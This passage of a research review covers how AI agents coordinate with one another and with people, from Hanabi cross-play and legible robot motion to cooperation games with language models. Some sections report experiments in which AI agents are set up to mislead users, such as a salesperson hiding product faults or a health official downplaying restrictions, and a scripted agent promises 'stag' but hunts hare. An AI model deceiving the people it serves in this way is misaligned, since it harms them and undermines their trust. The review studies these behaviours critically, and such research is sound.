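Agents can also send informative messages that nobody uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Ryan Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguished *positive signalling*, where the message depends on what the sender knows or is about to do, from *positive listening*, where the receiver acts differently because of the message. If Alice turns the light on only for cats but Bob always quits, Alice is signalling but Bob isn't listening in this sense.

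Researchers can test for signalling by counting how often each message accompanies each observation. To test for listening, they change the message, keep everything else the same, and check whether the receiver's action changes. Lowe and colleagues found pairs whose messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Anyone who had looked only at the messages would have concluded that these agents were communicating. A high task score doesn't prove communication either, since a pair may do well without using the channel.

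A pair that passes both tests may still be unable to communicate with other agents, because the tests show only that a code works within a team. Cross-play is needed to check whether the code works with anyone else.

### The lever game

*Zero-shot coordination* means coordinating with an independently made partner at the first meeting, without having agreed on a convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

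Agents that train together learn to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1, because the odd lever pays only 0.9. But each pair settles on its own lever, so an agent that meets a stranger from another pair has a one in nine chance of choosing the same one, for an expected payoff of 0.11. Two strangers do better with the odd lever, which earns them 0.9, because it is the only one they can both identify from the rules alone. It would still be their better choice if it paid only 0.2.

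Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, finds this answer by changing the partner during training. The agent trains with a copy of itself, but the copy sees the game with its interchangeable parts shuffled. In symbols, other-play looks for the policy π that maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ,

where J is the expected payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and a relabelling is any shuffle that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, the nine equal levers can change places, but the tenth has to stay where it is. A policy of pulling lever 3 therefore meets a partner who pulls any of the nine with equal probability, and scores 0.11. A policy of pulling the odd lever scores 0.9. In Forkel and colleagues' guessing game, either light code scores 0 under other-play, while paying to show Bob the animal scores 7.

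If one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too. Hu and colleagues prove that no other pair of training methods that is stable in this sense scores higher. The proof assumes that the levers have no labels. Two people facing levers numbered from 1 to 10 might well both choose number 1, but the zero-shot setting deliberately excludes such cues. Designers must also give the method a list of the game's symmetries, which may be hard to find outside a simple game.

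### Private codes in Hanabi

Most of the evidence on larger games comes from Hanabi, a card game in which teammates build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in the right order and can score up to 25 points. Players see one another's cards but not their own. They have a limited supply of hints, each pointing out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or rank. Hints must be true, but a team can give them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left.

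Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and tested them in two-player games. The base method was one of the strongest at the time. The researchers also trained some agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
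| Base method with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods performed almost equally well in self-play, but agents trained with the base method did far worse in cross-play. In one pairing, both agents signalled and listened, but they used different codes. One hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this as an instruction to play the second card.

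Other-play prevents this mistake by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so agents can't give any single colour a secret meaning. They can still develop a code that treats all colours alike. One agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent trained the same way. Card prediction helped slightly more than other-play, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on what they could be confident about. The two methods worked best together.

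### Ignoring what a partner might have meant

In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), much the same team proposed a method that needs no list of symmetries. The agents interpret every past action as if a player following some fixed policy, usually a random one, had chosen it, but they expect all future actions to be sensible. If a partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green, because the rules guarantee that much and a random player would have had no reason for giving the hint.

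The guessing game shows why the method treats past and future actions differently. If Alice uses the light, Bob treats it as a random choice, sees no reason to prefer either guess, and quits for 1 point. If she gives up 3 points to show him the animal, he guesses correctly. Alice expects this, so she shows him the animal and they earn 7 points. An older approach trains an agent to respond to a partner whose future actions are also random. If Bob chose at random between "cat", "dog" and quitting, showing him the animal would lose Alice 2.67 points on average, so she would quit.

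Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning leads to a single policy for any given assumption about past play, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents. In Hanabi, agents that used only the literal content of hints scored 20.92 in self-play. Agents with private codes score about 24, so such codes add at most about three points in this game.

Agents can recover most of that difference by repeating the process. A second-level agent interprets past actions as if they came from a first-level player, who would share useful facts and avoid bad moves. If such a player passes up an action that looks good, the second-level agent can infer that the player knows a reason not to take it. Conventions then develop in the same order in every run. In a later test by Forkel and colleagues, sixth-level agents scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play.

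### Simpler explanations for failure with strangers

Later work has questioned how often agents need special methods to play with strangers. Another common test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Tobias Gessler and colleagues found that agents failed with unfamiliar partners mostly because those partners led them into situations they had never met in training. When the researchers added such situations to training, independently trained agents coordinated well. A low cross-play score can therefore have causes other than clashing conventions. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game was a poor test of zero-shot coordination, and built a version in which the players have different information.

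Forkel and colleagues found that a standard training method also does well in Hanabi if one setting is changed. During training, agents usually receive a small bonus for keeping their choices random, which stops them from settling too early on a poor strategy. With a larger bonus, an accidental habit such as Bob's 55–45 split shrinks back towards an even split instead of growing. After training, the agents always take the action they had come to prefer. The table compares a small bonus of 0.01 with a larger one of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players.

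| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, larger bonus | Cross-play, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, agents that scored nearly full marks in their own teams scored almost nothing in teams of four or five agents that hadn't trained together. With the larger bonus, two-player teams lost 0.03 points in self-play and gained 9 in cross-play, slightly more than off-belief learning achieved. Each average comes from only four or five training runs, but the gains are far larger than the reported errors. The results suggest that some earlier failures in Hanabi occurred because researchers had left the bonus, an ordinary training setting, too low.

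Forkel and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of this training always leads to the same policy, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. They had claimed the same for training in separate steps, which is how all real training works, but withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in the proof.

The shared policy may still be bad. If letting Bob see the animal lowers the reward by 8 instead of 3, two strangers should still do it, because it earns them 2 and quitting earns 1. But during training Bob sometimes acts at random. If every mistake he makes is a wrong guess, Alice gains from letting him see the animal only if he is right more than 95% of the time, compared with 70% when the reduction is 3. When training included enough randomness to prevent a private code, Alice learned to quit. The same problem appeared in Yokai, another cooperative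 card game, where self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play.

### Training agents to reveal their goals

An agent can also choose actions that make its goal easy to infer, without relying on a code. In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early attempt at this, Roy, Barde and colleagues rewarded agents for predicting their teammates' actions and for being predictable themselves. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, this raised the average score from 159 to 216. Rewarding prediction alone raised it only to 183, so being predictable seems to have helped too. But the combined reward lowered the score from 18.1 to 8.8 in a task where two agents were tied together and each had its own landmark to reach. This was the only one of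 the four main tasks in which the agents' interests conflicted.

Liu and colleagues trained agents to be legible. In their maze task, a leader knows which of four exits is correct, and a follower must infer it from the leader's movements. Both have to reach the exit, and every step carries a penalty. The follower updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, much like the observer in Dragan and colleagues' formula. The leader earns a bonus whenever a step brings those beliefs closer to the truth, and loses the same amount if a later step undoes the gain. This keeps the leader from accumulating bonuses by walking in circles, as long as the follower's beliefs are the same each time the leader returns to its starting point.

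Liu and colleagues' best legible agents scored 0.89 in the maze, compared with 0.54 for the best of five ordinary methods. This difference is weaker evidence for legibility than it appears, because the legible agents also had an explicit way to infer goals, which the ordinary methods lacked. With two other learning algorithms, the legible agents scored −0.19 and −0.11, well below the best ordinary method.

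Comparing the same algorithm with and without the bonus gives a fairer estimate. The bonus raised the success rate from 15% to 20% with one algorithm and by 10 percentage points with the other. Larger bonuses made performance worse. In the most successful version, a larger bonus helped the follower identify the exit sooner and more often, but the pair's score fell sharply, probably because the leader focused too much on showing where it was going rather than getting there.

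In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) made a cleaner comparison by varying only the leader, which was either efficient or legible. Both conditions used the same kind of follower, which inferred the leader's goals and acted on them. The follower's policy stayed fixed while the leader learned to be legible, so the follower could not learn a private code from it.

In the first task, the two agents had to meet at six food items in an order that only the leader knew. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes, and about equally fast on the other two. The follower identified each item between half a step and one step sooner on grids of up to 8 by 8 squares, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger grids. A bigger grid gives the leader more routes to choose from, including some that lead away from the wrong items.

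The pattern reversed when the targets could run away. Two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order. On a 10 by 10 grid, a legible leader cut the average time from about 113 steps to 90. On a 15 by 15 grid, a legible leader still helped the follower identify the next prey sooner, but the hunt took about 135 steps with or without one. On the largest grid, legibility changed neither how soon the follower identified the prey nor how long the hunt took. Faria and colleagues suggest that a legible leader spends time signalling while the prey escape or gather, and that larger grids give the prey more room to do so.

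Neither study shows how the benefit changes with the number of legible teammates. Faria and colleagues' training method allows for any number, but their teams always had one leader and one follower. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the bonus but not the number of agents that received it. In these tasks, the value of another legible agent should depend on whether a teammate needs to learn something from it. If only the leader knows the goal, the leader learns nothing new about it from a legible follower. In Liu and colleagues' second task, however, three agents move in a chain and the last can see only the middle one, so a legible leader may not help the last agent unless the middle one is legible too.

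### How different the strangers are

Most cross-play tests pair strangers that the same researchers trained with the same program, changing only the random starting point. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this similarity inflates the scores. They built 22 versions of a program that used other-play, varying details such as the type of network and the learning schedule, and trained eight sets of agents for Yokai with each. After discarding the 11 versions whose agents played badly even in self-play, they found that agents scored 4.85 with partners from a different version and 4.89 with partners from their own. The difference is well within the margin of error.

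This supports the usual shortcut, though only for one game and one way of avoiding private codes. All the versions also came from the same team, whereas two companies working from the same description might interpret it differently. If the companies hadn't agreed on a training method, they would face the harder problem that *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) calls ad hoc teamplay, in which teammates may have been trained with entirely different methods.

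Simulation allows comparisons that are impossible with people. Forkel and colleagues changed one number in the training program, kept the game and the network the same, and tested the resulting agents over 5,000 games. They can therefore attribute the improvement in cross-play to the bonus with more confidence than Charness could have in his comparison of students in two cities.

This control requires a much simpler world. In Hanabi, the agents know the rules completely, share every point, and can trust every hint. In the maze, the follower knows that there are only four possible exits. It also knows that the leader's goal is to be followed, so it never has to consider whether a detour is meant to mislead it. The zero-shot tests also make coordination harder than it often is in practice, because the agents can't use labels, ask questions, or adjust to a partner over several games.

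## Experiments pairing people with machines

In Faria and colleagues' simulations, the follower inferred its leader's goal with a formula the designers had chosen. People don't use such a formula. They may distrust a machine, double-check it or fail to look at it, so a design that works among trained agents can still fail with a human partner.

Experiments with people also differ in what participants are told about the machine. In some they learn a robot's goal, in others an agent's plan or reasoning, and in others only that their partner is a machine. Findings about one kind of disclosure may not hold for another.

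### Showing a goal through movement

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues asked 18 people to prepare tea orders with a robot. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant gathered matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The sooner participants worked out which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start. In the main test, the two possible cups stood close together and far from the robot, which made its goal hard to guess.

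Every participant worked with three kinds of movement. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could wander. Predictable motion took an efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated the path to make the goal clear early. Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Functional motion did much worse than either. But the researchers had generated several functional paths and used the least legible one, so a typical path might have done better.

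Recognising the cup sooner didn't clearly speed up the whole task. Fifteen participants finished faster with legible motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Video recordings showed that some people started early and then looked back at the robot to check their guess. The researchers also made all the movements last equally long, even though the legible path was less direct. At a fixed speed, the robot would have taken longer to follow that path, offsetting some of the time its partner gained.

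Legible motion made no difference when the cups were far apart, because the predictable path was already clear enough. One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order in every test round. He then identified the right cup very quickly, even with functional motion, because he knew the robot's plan without having to interpret its movements.

Participants tended to rate legible motion as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable. In an online follow-up, 16 people were only asked which of two videos matched what they expected, and they chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. When people work with a robot, their ratings of its predictability may therefore partly measure how easy it is to work with.

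Newer studies have changed what the robot's movement conveys. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person steers a robot that guesses the intended goal and helps to reach it. The robot moves in a way that reveals its guess, so the user can tell whether it has understood. This legible motion reduced the user's control effort by 27% but lengthened the average task by about 12%, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. The extra time may be worthwhile for someone with a motor impairment but not on a production line. Tests with simulated users had overstated the benefit, showing a 47% reduction in effort.

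*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies the corridor problem, in which two people keep stepping to the same side. It compares a robot that reveals its destination with robots that reveal which side they will pass on, including some that adapt to the person's reaction. The effects of legible motion depended on what the robot expressed and on whether the person was distracted. Distraction plausibly matters because a person has to watch a movement to learn from it. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) examines information about the angle at which a person will have to grasp an object that a robot is holding out.

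If the best amount of exaggeration varies with the task and the person, a robot needs to be able to adjust it. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a planner that can do this, but tests it only in simulated reaching tasks. None of these newer studies repeats the tea experiment, so the 33% figure still comes from 18 people in one laboratory.

### Cheap talk with a learning algorithm

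The tea makers and the robot wanted the same thing. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, studied repeated games in which the players' interests partly conflict. They first compared 25 algorithms and found that one called S++ did well by every measure they used. S++ switches between ready-made strategies, called experts. One expert, for example, offers a fair arrangement and punishes a partner who departs from it. S++ also has an aspiration level, which is the payoff per round that it treats as achievable, and it considers only experts that could reach this level. After following one expert for m rounds, it updates the level:

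new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those rounds,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λᵐ is 0.5, the old aspiration is 3 and the recent payoff averages 1, the new aspiration is 2. Disappointing partners therefore lead S++ to settle for less.

S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself. When it played with people, the pair reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

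Crandall and colleagues then built a version called S#, which can send messages. Before each round, both players choose messages from a fixed list and send them at the same time. S# announces its current expert's plan, and it favours experts that fit its partner's latest proposal. Its messages are cheap talk, but they also reveal part of its policy.

In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played three games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. Exchanging messages doubled the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether a person played with another person or with S#. Because both players could send messages and respond to them, this comparison measures the effect of two-way communication rather than of S#'s messages alone. In a game about sharing a set of blocks, an early version of S# that sent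 messages but ignored the replies still earned substantially more with human partners than it did without messages, which suggests that sending messages helps even when the sender ignores the replies.

Two copies of S# cooperated more consistently than any pair that included a person. Even without messages, they cooperated about as often as people who could talk. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two behaviors: S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established, and it usually did what it had signaled it would do. Many people defected after several cooperative rounds, which almost always cost them money, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if people had shared these behaviors and nothing else had changed.

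### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Many of those volunteers couldn't tell S# from a person. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when people believe they know whether their partner is a person or a machine. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and half with S++. In each half, they told some participants the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told.

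Participants cooperated 46% of the time with S++ and 41% of the time with people, averaged over both labels. Calling the partner a machine lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the algorithm's advantage. The label had no statistically significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third. The gap persisted through all 50 rounds, so experience with the partner's behaviour did not correct the initial bias.

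The bias may also have reinforced itself. People who knew they were playing with S++ defected more, so its aspiration level fell further and it became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the machine like a human. These people cooperated no more than those who had only learned that their partner was a machine.

This disclosure concerned the machine's identity, not its policy. S++ ran the same program under both labels, and the word "machine" didn't indicate how it would respond to a defection. Participants would have learned from a description of its policy that it tends to reward cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The label also lowered cooperation when it was false, so participants can't have been reacting only to accurate knowledge of their partner. Ishowo-Oloko and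 colleagues make the same distinction between how a machine thinks and what it is, and suggest that future experiments test descriptions of a machine's abilities. Their result is evidence that disclosing a machine's identity can reduce cooperation, but not evidence against explaining its policy.

A label can also leave people unsure who benefits from their cooperation. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants cared substantially more about the machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. When they had no information about the earnings, they showed only weak concern. People may therefore be reluctant to cooperate with machines partly because they reasonably believe that defecting harms no one.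 The paper also found that earlier experiments differed drastically in who received the machine's earnings and in what participants knew about this, so their results are hard to compare.

### Partners that can hold a conversation

Since then, researchers have replaced fixed lists of phrases with language models. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, the players exchanged two rounds of messages. In the main experiment, everyone knew whether their partner was a machine. The researchers instructed some agents to be selfish, some to help their human partner, and some to be fair, which meant balancing both players' interests with a slight preference for their own.

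People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people (a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, not statistically significant). They cooperated less with the helpful agents, by 0.52 standard deviations, and less still with the selfish ones, by 0.97. The results were similar when participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. Telling people that their partner is a machine therefore doesn't always reduce cooperation, at least when the machine can talk and behaves in a way people respond to.

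The helpful agents did worse even though they always kept their promises. People broke their own promises to these agents more often than to fair agents. Participants who met fair agents mostly expected other people to cooperate with the agents, while those who met helpful agents were split between expecting people to repay the help and expecting them to exploit it. These expectations were the strongest predictor of what participants themselves did. Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises. However, the three kinds of agents also differed in their reasoning and general behaviour, so this result doesn't show that breaking a promise helps.

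Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, a player gets 30 if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After each round there is a 0.8 chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

As in Skyrms's repeated game, this turns the dilemma into a kind of stag hunt. With these payoffs, conditional cooperation is better than constant defection for anyone who thinks the partner is more than about 27% likely to choose it too. The threshold in Skyrms's example is two-thirds. A conversation only has to make the partner seem reliable enough to pass the lower threshold.

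The experiment's 234 participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to GPT-5.2, 84% when they could chat before the first round of each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos modeled their experiment on an earlier one with pairs of people, in which talking before every round raised cooperation more than talking only before the first. They suggest that the extra chats added almost nothing here because GPT-5.2 was already predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games in ten and rarely defected first, so there were few broken agreements to repair.

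With chat before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though this difference was only marginally significant and faded in later games. People who could chat therefore showed no sign of cooperating less with machines, but because the experiment had no human pairs without chat, it can't show whether chat removed such a tendency.

People also seemed to use different policies with the two kinds of partner. Against another person, the most common policy was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. Against GPT-5.2, it was unconditional cooperation, though these two policies are hard to tell apart when defections are rare. GPT-5.2 played roughly tit-for-tat. Unlike Wang and colleagues' helpful agents, it therefore punished defection, and its partners played it again in the next round.

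### Showing plans and uncertainty

In a supervised team, the person decides what to do and the machine advises. Participants in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) directed several unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and at every level the agent was wrong in three of them because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

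The agent's advice was right only 62.5% of the time, so operators had to learn when to overrule it. Greater transparency improved their performance and increased their trust in the agent, without adding to their workload or slowing their responses. Earlier studies had found similar benefits, but with more work and slower decisions for operators. The gain in performance matters more than the gain in trust, because operators who trust a faulty agent more can also follow its mistakes more often.

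Information about uncertainty had more mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated a similar interface, people seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed the agent's uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reported that adding information about uncertainty didn't increase trust any further. This need not be a fault, since an agent that shows it may be wrong gives people a reason to check its advice.

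*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found the reverse, that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved people's perception of the collaboration but not their performance. Researchers need to measure both, because people's opinion of an interface doesn't reliably show whether it helps them.

### Showing reasoning when interests conflict

The vehicle operators and their agent had the same goals. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI partner whose interests differed from the user's. The agent occasionally showed the user its written reasoning in some conditions and hid it in others. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations in which a language model also played the user, then used the same design with 290 people.

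Two of the five scenarios were negotiations in which the AI was a hiring manager and the user a job candidate. In the high-stakes version, whenever one side gained a point on salary or starting date, the other lost one. In the low-stakes version, the starting date mattered three times as much to the manager as to the candidate. Agreeing on the manager's preferred date instead of the candidate's then added 1,600 points to their combined total, so the two could gain from learning each other's priorities. In the other three scenarios, the AI had a reason to mislead the user. It acted as a salesperson withholding facts about a product, an assistant concealing a mismatch in professional interests, and a health official downplaying travel restrictions.

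The table shows the main effects of revealing the agent's reasoning. A language model scored the conversations, and the human participants gave their own ratings.

| Scenario | Simulated users, model's scores | Human users, model's scores | Human users, their own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes hiring | Little effect | Fewer points | Less truthful, goals less achieved |
| Low-stakes hiring | Little effect | More points | Less truthful, goals less achieved |
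| Salesperson | Less truthful, less learned | More truthful, more learned | Less truthful |
| Assistant | Mostly weak effects | Goals more achieved, less warm | Goals less achieved, warmer |
| Health official | Better communication | Goals more achieved | Goals more achieved, less truthful |

The simulations predicted the human results poorly. In the hiring scenarios, users' personalities had the strongest effects in the simulations, but the agent's transparency mattered most with real people. In the sales scenario, the effects on the model's scores reversed direction. Cohen and colleagues cite a similar problem in research that repeated 156 psychological experiments with language models. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but those effects were two to three times as large as in people.

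Participants often judged the agent less truthful when they could see its reasoning, even where the model rated it more truthful. This may have been sensible, since someone who reads that a salesperson has a reason to hide a product's faults should become more suspicious, even if the salesperson is now speaking more honestly. More trust would not necessarily be better for a user facing such an agent.

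These findings are tentative. Each scenario had 58 human participants, divided among several versions of the agent, and the statistical method estimated the relative strength of effects without testing their significance. Most participants also scored high on agreeableness, which may have hidden some effects of personality. The simulations used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models might imitate people better, but that would have to be checked against human participants again.

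## Language-model agents in coordination games

Cohen and colleagues' simulated users were poor stand-ins for people, so games between language models are mainly evidence about how language models behave. Unlike the agents trained to play Hanabi, these models start with a shared language. In a stag hunt, a model can announce that it will hunt stag without first inventing a code, but the other models may not rely on the announcement, and the model may not follow through.

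### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four models play the stag hunt with a prize of 10. In a group of this size, hunting stag is the better choice only if each of the other players is at least 67% likely to do the same. The models, all released in 2024, were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. They range from 70 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

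When the four different models couldn't communicate, they cooperated 0% of the time. When each could broadcast one word before every round, the rate rose to 96.7%. Groups made up of two pairs, each pair from a single model family, cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them.

This game suits cheap talk unusually well. A hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, so a player who hunts hare gains nothing by lying. Every player sees every message, and they don't need to agree on a code because "stag" names the action. That word made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds, and Madmoun and Lahlou found that vaguer words such as "together" were less effective.

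The instructions also differed, which may have exaggerated the effect. Both versions described hare as the safe, low-risk outcome, but only silent agents were told to consider the risk of coordination failure. Agents that exchanged messages were first asked for a word that would help them coordinate, then told to consider whether the words signalled cooperation or a trick.

Later papers also leave the exact figure in doubt. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, reran the game with messages, using the same four models. Individual agents chose stag 89% of the time, and all four did so in 77% of rounds. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, cite the original result as 48.3% instead of 96.7%, without explaining the difference. All these figures are far above zero, but none of the three papers shows how much of the gain would remain if the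 prompts differed only in the communication channel.

### More cooperation, but perhaps less to share

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game, where the players' interests conflict. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players share it equally, so a player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back. Players can then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent removes three from the target, destroying four in total.

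| Pot multiplied by | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. If the game lasted ten rounds, as the paper states, the contributions imply that players with messages would have earned about 285 tokens each before punishment, so punishment reduced their earnings by about 158 tokens. The same calculation gives a loss of about 73 tokens without messages. With a multiplier of 4, players get back every token they contribute, so the conflict between individual and group interest largely disappears.

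However, the reported payoffs don't fit a ten-round game. With a multiplier of 4, players who all contribute everything earn 80 tokens each per round, or 800 over ten rounds if nobody punishes. The reported 480.0 is exactly what they would earn in six rounds. Heavy punishment could also explain the shortfall, but OpenAI's models averaged exactly 480.0 in the same condition, which would be an odd coincidence. If the games with messages lasted six rounds and the others ten, messages would have raised the average payoff per round from 18.4 to 21.3 with the multiplier of 1.6. The result is therefore weak evidence that messages lower language models' payoffs, although it illustrates why researchers need to measure payoffs as well as cooperation.

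The OpenAI models, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview from 2024, played only this version of the game. Their cooperation rose from 0% to 100% when they could send messages. Madmoun and Lahlou present this result as support for their findings in general, but it doesn't show how those models play the stag hunt.

### An agent that says stag and hunts hare

El Mir and colleagues studied what happens when one player lies. "Byzantine" in their title refers to a computer science problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The liar was a fixed script, not a language model, and it always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. Each game lasted five rounds, and the other players could see everyone's past messages and actions.

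Under the rules, a group with such a member can never catch the stag, so its success rate is 0%. The experiment measured how the other agents responded. The table shows how often they chose stag in each round, over 20 games per condition.

| Liars in the group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
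| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, who hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Almost all the agents believed the first round of messages. Many stopped hunting stag after the first betrayal, but others continued. When one agent always lied, the others averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they would have earned by hunting hares.

After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched to hare for the rest of the game every time, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. In the final round of one game, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that one player had consistently hunted hare, but that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment also hunted stag too often after learning that a partner had hunted hare, but their mistake was more understandable because the partner had been playing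 with someone else.

Other agents were too suspicious. In further groups, GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had lied. In one case, all the messages pointed towards stag, but GPT-4o reasoned that differences in capitalisation might indicate uncertainty. A model's response to a liar can also change with the group. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026 and the newest model in the study, always gave up after a betrayal in groups of four, but did so in only 8 of 14 games in groups of six.

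Agents can sometimes do better by continuing to cooperate after one lie. When the liar hunts hare only half the time, its three companions can expect 5 points each per round if they all keep hunting stag, compared with 3 from hunting hare. They do worse if only some of them give up, and in the experiment they averaged 2.37. After a single betrayal, an agent can't know which kind of liar it has met or what its honest companions will decide.

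The constant liar's messages hurt the other agents without benefiting the liar. It got 3 points per round, which it could have had without sending any messages, while agents in groups without a liar averaged 8. In Aumann's version of the stag hunt, a hare hunter gains when others believe a false promise, so that game would be a better test of lying for profit. The experiment also doesn't measure how often language models choose to lie, because a script sent the false messages.

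### Telling agents that they see only some messages

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see, this time without a liar. In a ring, each agent saw messages from two neighbours but not from the third companion. In a star, the central agent saw every message, and the others saw only the central agent's messages. The researchers told only some groups about these limits. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

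| Messages visible to each agent | Agents told what they could see | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The centre's only (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that knowing about the missing messages destroyed cooperation, because agents in the ring who weren't told about them missed just as many and still cooperated perfectly. They suggest that revealing a system's structure to its agents can harm coordination.

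The told and untold groups also differed in other ways, which weakens the support for that conclusion. The prompt for groups that were not told also omitted the number of players, so an agent that saw two words could not work out that a third was missing. Its record of earlier rounds left out hidden players' actions too. The prompt for told groups added an instruction to think about what unseen players might have said, and then the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" These differences seem to matter even when nothing is hidden, since agents that saw every message cooperated 70% of the time with one prompt and 100% with the other.

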